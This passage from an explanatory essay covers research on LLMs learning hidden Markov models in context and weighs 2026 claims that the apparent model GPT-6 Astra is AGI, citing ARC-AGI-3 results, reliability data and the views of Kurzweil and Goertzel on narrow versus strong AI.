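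Prompts also contain jumps that a real biography wouldn't, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps are misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more evidence than the jumps take away, which is why longer examples help.

They tested the idea on artificial documents. Each concept was an HMM with its own transition table. They generated 1,000 documents, containing about 10 million tokens in all, from a mixture of five concepts, and trained small neural networks to predict the next token. They then gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the results were:

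| Network | Parameters | Prediction error on new documents (lower is better) | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. It outperformed the transformers with about a quarter of the largest one's parameters, so attention is not necessary for in-context learning. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because an LSTM works more like an HMM. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites other work in which transformers were less effective at learning certain HMMs than recurrent networks, which include LSTMs.

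In this setting, the transformer needed training on a mixture of concepts to learn from examples in its prompt. When Xie and colleagues trained it on a single concept, extra examples didn't help. Training on random transitions between tokens didn't work either, although the network then saw every possible transition. The ability was also fragile, since reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

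### Hidden states inside a transformer

The best possible predictor of an HMM's signals tracks the probability of each hidden state, as the forward algorithm does. Researchers call these probabilities a "belief state", though the term does not imply that the predictor has a mind.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on only the signals from HMMs with three to five hidden states. To look for belief states inside each network, the researchers used linear regression to test whether weighted sums of its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a prediction, matched the correct probabilities of the hidden states.

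For one HMM with three states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression recovered the same fractal from the 64 activations at each position. When the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared, so it was not an artifact of the regression.

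A network could pass this test by storing only its prediction for the next token, so Shai and colleagues used a second HMM to check whether it stored more. This HMM emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between points in the network's representation with the distances between the true belief states and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The network was therefore storing information that it would need only for later predictions.

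These results show that the information is present, but not how the network calculates it. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network follows Bayes' rule, and they cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task with the three digits but doesn't store belief states in this simple form. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent networks contain the same geometry, so the geometry seems to come more from prediction than from the transformer's design.

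### Ordinary LLMs on HMM data

Shai and colleagues trained their networks only on HMM data. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Qwen and Llama models already trained on ordinary text and code. They generated sequences from 234 HMMs, with 2 to 64 hidden states, and asked the models to predict the next signal. They didn't change the models' parameters or tell the models anything about the HMMs.

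With up to 2,048 signals in the prompt, the LLMs often came close to the accuracy of the Viterbi algorithm using the true tables. They did best when the HMM was not very random and the influence of its starting state faded quickly. The speed of fading depends on a number called λ₂, which for a two-state HMM is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus 1. For the voice detector, λ₂ is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. The starting state's influence is multiplied by λ₂ at every step, so about 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. With a λ₂ of 0.99, about 90% remains, and on HMMs like that the LLMs needed much longer prompts or never reached the Viterbi algorithm's accuracy. The Viterbi algorithm also became less accurate in the hardest cases.

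The LLMs also did better than Baum–Welch, even though Dai and colleagues gave that algorithm the number of hidden states. Baum–Welch improved slowly and was often unreliable.

Researchers then tested LLMs on data from real animals. In one experiment, mice turned a wheel to show on which side of a screen a pattern had appeared. An HMM that neuroscientists designed for this task predicted the mice's choices with an average accuracy of 82.2%. An LLM reached 86.2% on seven mice once its prompt contained more than 1,000 trials. In a harder experiment, rats had to learn which side was giving rewards as the odds gradually changed. The LLM's predictions hardly improved with a longer prompt and were much less accurate than those of a specialized model.

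The neuroscientists wanted to know how a mouse switches between strategies, which the HMM's tables describe. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that getting such tables out of an LLM is difficult, so an LLM may not be more useful to a neuroscientist even when it predicts better.

### What do the LLMs compute?

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of LLMs as they processed HMM data, and reached different conclusions. Balcells and colleagues tested six open models on 40 HMMs. They had designed 30 of these, so those sequences were unlikely to be in the training data. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q". Predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear regression could recover the belief states from the activations, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

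They also altered the activations to correspond to a different belief state. The model's predictions shifted toward those the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state did not produce the target predictions. This is stronger evidence than regression alone because it suggests that the model uses the information.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 LLMs with several standard algorithms on 75 HMMs. They ruled out Baum–Welch because it behaved too differently from the LLMs, but no single algorithm matched the LLMs everywhere. They then altered the activations of one small Qwen model. The most effective changes were based on a predictor that uses only the last few signals, so they concluded that LLMs approximate the answer from a few recent signals without carrying out the forward algorithm's full calculation.

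They also found that a model can contain information without using it. For one HMM where tracking the hidden state mattered, regression could already find the belief state in the first three layers, but altering those layers did not steer the predictions. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, regression found the belief state, but no alteration steered the predictions.

Although the two studies draw different conclusions, both sets of results are consistent with an LLM that holds a rough version of the belief state, built mostly from recent signals. Balcells and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as good as those of a model that remembers the last three to five signals, which fits the idea that it relies on a short stretch of signals. They also found that its internal belief states contained more information than a predictor that remembers one signal would need,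 but this doesn't rule out an approximation based on four or five signals.

### Which system can take over the other's job?

An LLM can learn to do an HMM's task from examples in its prompt. If someone pastes in a few thousand signals from a simple enough process, the LLM can make predictions close to the best possible. The voice detector accepts only two signals, quiet and loud, and no sequence of them will enable it to translate a sentence or give it any of the LLM's other skills.

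But an HMM can do a limited kind of in-context learning. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that many HMMs, each for a different task, can form a single large one. If five HMMs have ten states each, the combined model has 50 states, and each state records both the task and the position within it. The forward algorithm can then infer the task from a prompt without any change to the tables. For Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, such a combined HMM would be the ideal predictor.

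Whoever builds the combined model has to know all five tasks in advance, though, and the number of states grows with the number of tasks. If tasks can differ in 30 independent yes-or-no ways, the model again needs more than a billion states. So no HMM that people could build can replace an LLM, although one that could is mathematically possible.

The LLM also needs far more computation for the same skill. The voice detector has five adjustable numbers, while Qwen3.5-9B has about 9 billion. The HMM is the better choice for a phone that only has to detect when somebody is speaking.

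### Problems unlike the training data

These experiments don't make clear how far in-context learning extends beyond a model's training data. Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on prompts from five new concepts, yet ordinary LLMs can predict HMMs that researchers invented to test them. The most obvious explanation is that LLMs' training data is more varied, since training on five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general, whereas the internet contains an enormous number of patterns. Newer models may also be better at in-context learning. Zekri and colleagues found that on randomly generated Markov chains, the errors of Mistral and Gemma models fell with longer prompts roughly as their theory predicted, while those of the older Llama 2 models did not.

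However, a new HMM may not be a new kind of problem for an LLM. Its tables are unfamiliar, but LLMs get plenty of practice from ordinary text at noticing which symbols tend to follow which. If that skill is enough to predict the HMM's signals, the LLMs were only applying it to new data. Evidence from Dai and colleagues' 2026 study points to this explanation, since the LLMs relied on the last few signals even where a longer memory would have given better predictions.

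Predicting the next letter is also a poor test of reasoning. None of these tasks required a plan or a proof, so they can't show whether an LLM could work through an unfamiliar problem that requires one, or whether statistical approximation falls short of intelligence, as some critics hold. The experiments on pretrained models mostly used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because researchers need access to the activations.

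They also measured only what a model predicts directly from its prompt. An LLM with a programming tool could instead write the Baum–Welch algorithm and run it on the data. It would then be using the narrow tool rather than imitating it, so its own short memory for signals would matter much less.

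## Whether current AI systems meet the definitions

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra, an LLM that OpenAI released on September 3. Neither named a test the model had passed, so anyone checking the claim has to choose a definition and then look for relevant results.

### What Brockman and Huang said

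At a press briefing for the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reported. He expected people to look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as leaving the decision to the reader before saying, "I think we're there."

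When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted by Spyglass. Previously, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it reached AGI. Tech Trenches reports that in April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology could do. That removed one financial reason for announcing AGI, though an announcement can still help a company raise money.

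OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived." He gave no definition, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make him wrong.

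Huang had also said in March that AGI already existed. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang had in mind an agent whose app goes viral for a while, and he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia, according to R&D World. If AGI already existed in March, it could hardly have arrived in September unless he had changed the definition.

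Accounts differ on whether Brockman used a definition. The Next Web links his remark to OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", while the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found no particular definition in either man's statement. Even if he meant OpenAI's phrase, it doesn't specify how to check whether a system qualifies. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

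### Learning a game without instructions

The best evidence that Astra can handle unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions to learn what they do, work out the rules, guess the goal from very little feedback, and plan how to reach it. The games rely only on basic ideas that people share, such as what an object is, so wide reading is not supposed to help.

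To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The benchmark measures how efficiently a player learns as well as whether the player finishes. For example, someone who presses every button until a door opens has learned less efficiently than someone who works out the door's rule after three tries.

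ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

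| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures people usually quote are the best in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, reasoning effort matters a great deal, but more isn't always better, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, effort hardly matters. What the software carries over from one move to the next seems to matter far more than how long the model reasons before each move.

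Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an advance draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers attributed such shifting figures to repeated runs in search of the highest score. In this case, the table suggests that the figures differ because the first is the result at maximum effort and the second is the result at high effort. Quoting the best of six settings makes the model look slightly better, but the worst of the six is still 96.7%.

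In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected an AI that could solve these games to need many more actions than a person. It now finds that, once they have grasped the rules, leading models usually play about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it manages this. In one game with colored parts that lengthen and shorten, it used a shorthand nobody had taught it for the game, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for colors.

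### Does the harness belong to the system?

The same model scored 37 points higher in one harness than in the other, so the verdict on Astra depends partly on whether we judge the model alone or with its software.

Business Standard compares the Provider Adapter to the way a person remembers what they have just tried. The human testers kept their memories, while Astra in the Standard harness forgot everything except its own notes. ARC Prize's human baseline therefore doesn't show how well people would do under those conditions. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that intelligence tests can fail a capable test taker who is unused to the procedure, or pass one who has found a shortcut. Judging Astra by the 62.7% alone risks underrating it in the first way.

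A harness can also do too much of the task itself. If OpenAI's engineers had put a maze solver in it, they would deserve the credit for a high score on the mazes. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has already produced. That would be as useful for preparing a tax return as for solving a maze. Strong AI is a claim about a whole machine, so it seems right to count general-purpose software like this as part of the system and exclude anything people built specifically for the test.

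A third setup, PRO-LONG, is harder to classify because it let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Astra made these tools itself, so they don't raise the same problem as the engineers' maze solver. But the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair comparison would be with a human programmer who had a laptop.

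ARC Prize still regards the Standard harness as an important test because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. If that is a requirement for AGI, Astra does not meet it.

Despite the higher score, ARC Prize wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is not true of most jobs. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has shown this only for one family of games.

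The count of actions also leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. His objection is serious under Chollet's definition, which takes prior experience into account, but it matters less for strong AI, since an employer can use a skilled machine however much it had to read first.

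### The tests the AGI Society collected

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It starts from the fact that no test is generally accepted. It cites evidence from earlier GPT models, rather than Astra, for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. A machine passes the Lovelace test by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design.

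For Astra itself, the Society lists these results, all of which come from OpenAI:

| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software engineering and system administration | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes with many steps | 41.4% |

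Astra does much better on the mathematics, which almost no one could do, than on the business processes, which sound fairly ordinary. But we can't tell from the scores alone how it compares with people. We would need to know whether a good office worker gets 50% or 95% on the same office tasks before saying that Astra's 59.3% falls short of human ability.

One demanding proposal comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who expects rapid progress. They drew up ten very different tasks and count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. A few days later he put Astra's total at one or two, still below the threshold of eight, according to Business Today's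 *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Nearly everyone would also fail the bet's test, which includes writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery good enough for a Nobel. A reader of the bet objected that such feats go well beyond AGI, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also argues that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. A machine could do the work of any competent lawyer, accountant or engineer and still fail, so Astra's failure is weak evidence against calling it strong AI.

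Physical work is a more basic gap. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. The AGI Society's listed results for Astra cover subjects such as reasoning, software and professional work, all done on a computer. Astra would need a robot body to attempt the coffee test. Most people could probably pass it, and *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a personal website that tracks progress, lists making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen among the likely abilities of a median human.

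The AGI Society objects to adding together the abilities of one company's systems to cover all these tests. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and verify it. Outside mathematicians still had to examine it. The Society regards the proof as evidence about what OpenAI can build and warns against treating it as something Astra can do.

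### Reliability, long jobs and lasting memory

A system that succeeds half the time can look impressive in a demonstration and still be unusable at work. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the longest task a system can do on its own shrinks from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Huxiu gives these figures for Astra, but they match what the testing organization METR measured for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They are safer to use as an illustration of how quickly the length falls when people demand more reliability than as measurements of Astra.

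Errors also build up over a long job. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and each has an 80% chance of success regardless of the others, the chance of finishing the job is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To finish it 80% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. Real systems can check their work and go back, so they may do better, but only if they detect their mistakes.

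Estimates of how often Astra makes things up vary widely. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% on its internal tests, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that OpenAI briefly changed the new figure to 2.0% before changing it back. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found a rate of 51%, down from 92%. The two tests can't be measuring the same thing, so we shouldn't average their results, but both show a large improvement. Only OpenAI's figure would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' limit of 5%.

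Artificial Analysis also found little overall progress on its broad index of tests, giving Astra the same score as Sol. On its test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below where Sol had. A ranking also depends on how good the competitors are, so this doesn't prove that Astra is worse at the work. Good results on tests like these would support a claim about economically valuable work, but Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left its own test of such work out of the launch materials.

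Longer trials show other weaknesses. Huxiu describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months. New shops run by people often lose money too, so the loss is weaker evidence of the AI's limits than the mistakes behind it. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved requests for time off without judgment. A program can pass a test about contracts or staffing and still fail to connect the two when it runs a business.

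Current systems also don't learn from a job the way an employee does. According to Huxiu, Astra drops the shorthand it invents for one task instead of building on it in the next. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this ability, because Astra only needs to remember the game it is playing.

The notes that the harness saves might still work as a memory. To find out, one could give a system the same job for several months and check whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the beginning. Employers expect this kind of improvement from an accountant over the first year, even one who starts out well.

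### The exchange in *Nature*

Well before Astra, researchers were arguing about whether AGI had arrived. In early 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* essay that it had. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus wrote a short reply in the same journal and published a longer version online. Their *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* says that much of the case for AGI rests on two premises: that broad success on tests, including the Turing test, is evidence of general intelligence, and that LLMs now succeed this broadly.

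The critics mostly attack the first premise. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in new situations, and that a fixed set of questions can't show that a system has it. Developers can train a model on the benchmark or on artificial data that closely resembles it. The critics also cite reports that chatbots such as Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges.

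Critics also argue that good answers can come from the wrong kind of process. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and humans rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgment while the LLMs gave confident verdicts. The critics conclude that LLMs are increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations, and that their defenders mistake this for intelligence.

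Astra's results weaken the argument about new situations. A player can't pass the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by recalling answers, because they depend on rules the player has to discover. Some of the games are public, so a developer could train a model on similar games, and the rules are much tidier than those of real life. Still, somebody who said in January that LLMs succeed only on familiar material would have to explain how an LLM learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person.

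The point about overconfidence has held up better, given the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, and so has the broader complaint about reliability. The critics' economic evidence is harder to use. They cite studies from 2023 of how much of people's work AI could do, which don't measure what a model from 2026 can do. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast could come true even if AI is capable, because companies could be slow to adopt it.

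The contrast between approximation and intelligence adds the least to the critics' argument. They appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but under that definition an agent's score depends only on the rewards it collects, not on how it collects them. A statistical approximation that achieved its goals in every environment would get the highest possible score. The definition therefore supports the critics' demand for a wide range of environments, but not their demand for the right kind of process.

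How a system works is still useful evidence about what it will do next. The LLMs that predicted hidden Markov models from the last few signals did well until a model needed a longer memory, and a researcher who knew how they worked would have known where to look for that failure. But the evidence against the system would then be the failure itself. If no such failure appeared across the whole range of human work, calling the system a mere approximation would be a claim about minds, closer to Searle's argument than to any claim about strong AI.

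Chen and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable if general intelligence means a very wide range of abilities, many at a human level and some unreliable. It goes too far if the term means that a machine can take over a skilled person's job and be trusted with it. Success on tests does not establish that ability, and the later evidence on long jobs and made-up facts counts against it.

### Judging by each definition

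The easiest definition to satisfy requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that LLMs were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser contrasts the first LLMs, which were general though barely articulate, with pocket calculators, which are superhuman at a narrow task. Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible.

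Most people expect more of AGI than that, and the other definitions set more demanding conditions:

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success in all computable environments | No pass mark | Nobody can compute the score |
| Chollet: efficiency in gaining skill | Plausibly, within unfamiliar games | Astra used fewer actions than people, but only after vast training |
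| Morris and colleagues: grades for performance and generality | Plausibly "emerging" general AI, but "competent" is doubtful | Very uneven results across tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not | Weak long-term memory and made-up facts |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | No good evidence that they do | Office results, reliability and physical work |
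| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapting to exceed humans at any human task | No | Physical tasks alone rule it out |
| Majumdar: competence on a named distribution of tasks | Yes for some distributions | A narrow choice of tasks makes it easy to pass |

OpenAI's charter also requires "highly autonomous" systems. Astra can pursue a goal through many steps without help, but Live Science reports that OpenAI has since abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI is therefore some way from letting it work unsupervised across the economy.

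A few failures shouldn't rule out a system as strong AI, since people have blind spots too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but a sensible definition allows for some failures like these. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But a machine that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do, at greater speed, would be most of the way to strong AI, and Astra can't be relied on to do all of it.

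Current AI systems don't clearly qualify as strong AI if the term means matching human ability across most intellectual tasks. They perform at or above expert level in some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they are much worse than an ordinary employee at remembering the previous month's work.

Current AI systems are still more general than hidden Markov models. An HMM speech recognizer couldn't make a move in one of ARC Prize's games, because it can't take actions. Astra played games that its developers had not described to it, using the same parameters it uses to write code and draft documents.

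The term "narrow AI" describes a hidden Markov model exactly, but it hardly fits Astra. Astra is limited in how reliably it works, how long it retains information and what it can do without a body. Engineers can work on each of these limits without first choosing a specific job for the system.

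## Whether better narrow tools lead to strong AI

Ray Kurzweil, who sold speech recognizers before he became known for his forecasts, expected strong AI to grow out of tools like these. In 2002 he called it the culmination of progress in narrow AI. In his view, engineers would keep improving and combining their tools until the result covered the full range of human abilities. Some critics reply that a narrow tool can improve for decades without getting any closer to general ability. Others think the question hardly matters, because specialized machines could together do all the useful work.

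The broadest AI systems so far, LLMs, came from training single large networks to predict text, not from joining HMMs together.

### Kurzweil's team of recognizers

In chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes a speech system that contained several recognizers. Some used Markov models and others used different methods. Software he calls the "expert manager" combined their answers. He proposes combining methods this way as the route to robust AI.

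Suppose three recognizers each get a word right 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and the manager picks the majority answer. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always failed on the same words, combining them would not improve accuracy, which is a good reason to combine methods that work differently.

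But the combined system still only recognizes speech, though it does so better than before. Engineers could add a translator and a chess program and have the manager send each request to the right one, but the system still couldn't help someone with a tax return. It gains new skills only when people add programs for them. For Kurzweil's argument to extend to strong AI, the system has to develop new skills on its own, and he later looked to the brain for a way to do this.

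### What a hierarchy adds to an HMM

Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* is about the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain where, he says, we do our thinking. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he said that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. He described the neocortex as a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times, with each module learning to recognize a pattern. Modules low in the hierarchy detect things like the crossbar of a capital A, while those at the top respond to irony or beauty.

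His evidence includes people blind from birth. In most people, the brain region V1 handles edges and shading, but in blind people it can process language instead. He reasons that if the same tissue can do either job, its method must be general enough for both.

Kurzweil thinks the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to that of a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a method he says he helped to pioneer. In an ordinary HMM, each state emits a signal. In a hierarchical one, a state can instead start another HMM and wait for it to finish. A model that reads printed words might work like this:

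1. The top level enters the state for the word "apple". This state emits nothing itself but starts a model of the word's letters.
2. The letter model enters its state for "a", which starts a model of the strokes in that letter.
3. The stroke model emits signals, one for each stroke, until it reaches an end state. It then hands control back to the letter model.
4. The letter model moves on to "p" and repeats the process. After the final "e" it hands control back to the top level, which moves on to the next word.

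The hierarchy lets the model track its position in a word while it processes the strokes of one letter. An ordinary HMM could do this only with a separate state for every combination of word, letter and stroke.

A hierarchical model also lets words share parts, so what it learns about the letter "p" in "apple" helps it read "paper". It needs much smaller transition tables, too. Suppose there are three levels, each model has 50 states, and all the words use the same 50 letter models. The one model at the top, 50 word models and 50 letter models then have about 250,000 table entries in total. An ordinary HMM that distinguished all 125,000 combinations of states would need about 15.6 billion.

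Finally, information can flow downward, from the word to its letters. Suppose the last letter of "apple" is smudged, and the visible strokes are twice as likely to come from an F as from an E. If the letters before it make E 19 times as likely as F, the combined odds are 19 to 2 in favor of E, or a probability of about 90%.

A hierarchy makes better use of an HMM's memory but does not remove its limit. With 125,000 combinations, the example can carry at most about 17 bits from past to future, which is too few to store even two words from a large vocabulary.

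The large speech recognizers of the 1990s already had this general structure, but people had chosen the levels and the connections between them. Kurzweil acknowledged that most hierarchical HMMs have "relatively fixed patterns of connections", whereas a brain builds its hierarchy from experience.

### Marcus's criticism, and what Kurzweil got right

Gary Marcus reviewed the book for *The New Yorker* in 2012. He thought only the theory's name was new. It resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more closely the work of Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who had proposed his own hierarchical model of the neocortex. Marcus wanted a working computer model as proof and pointed out that people had already built many similar machines, often with poor results.

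The demand for a working model was fair, because Kurzweil was making an engineering claim. If hierarchical HMMs were nearly enough for general intelligence, someone should have been able to build one that did several unrelated jobs. Fourteen years later, none of the leading broad systems is a hierarchical HMM. The book also favored HMMs and genetic algorithms, which improve a design by repeated variation and selection, over neural networks, the approach that worked.

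However, the poor results of earlier machines were weaker evidence than they seemed. Layered neural networks had also disappointed people for decades before larger datasets and faster chips made them useful. A method may fail at a small scale because it is a bad method or because it needs more data and computation, and Marcus's examples could not show which was the cause.

Kurzweil also gave three reasons why AI programs still fell short of people in 2012: developers rarely used powerful enough hardware, programs could not build their own hierarchies, and AI systems needed an education. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had got its education by processing 200 million pages of text in a matter of weeks. LLM developers later addressed all three problems by using far more computation, training networks whose many layers develop their own internal features,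 and educating those networks on a vast collection of text. Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist who also reviewed the book, mocked its plan as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn", which is a fairly accurate description of pretraining.

LLMs have some continuity with earlier narrow tools. The language model inside an HMM speech recognizer had the same basic task as an LLM, predicting the next word. It relied on counts of word sequences, and engineers could have improved those counts for another 30 years without getting a system that writes computer programs. Progress toward general ability came from using a different method for the same task.

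### Goertzel: the programmers supply the generality

Ben Goertzel shares Kurzweil's belief that strong AI is coming but disagrees about the role of narrow AI. In narrow AI, he argues, the general intelligence lies in the programmers. They study a problem, decide what matters about it, and write or train a program that handles it. The finished program contains the results of their thinking but can't repeat that thinking for another problem.

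HMMs fit this description closely. A more accurate speech recognizer would not have saved researchers any of the work of adapting HMMs to genes. If we measured progress toward strong AI by how much of the programmers' job the machine had taken over, decades of falling error rates would count as very little progress.

LLMs fit the description less well, because a user can give them a new task without an engineer's help. When Astra wrote its own pathfinding program for a maze game, it did work that Goertzel's argument assigns to the programmer. But developers still choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes an "invisible infrastructure" of human tuning, guesswork about network designs and specialization for each task, and argues that scale alone cannot close the gap between narrow and general intelligence. This reliance on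 people is a serious objection to calling LLMs self-sufficient, but it doesn't make them narrow, because the same tuned model handles thousands of tasks that its developers never considered individually.

The route to broadly capable AI was hard to predict. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), Goertzel praised Kurzweil's account of a future in which human-level AI first arrives through brain emulation, and offered an alternative in which it comes from AI systems unlike humans that operate in virtual worlds. The first broadly capable systems instead learned mostly from text.

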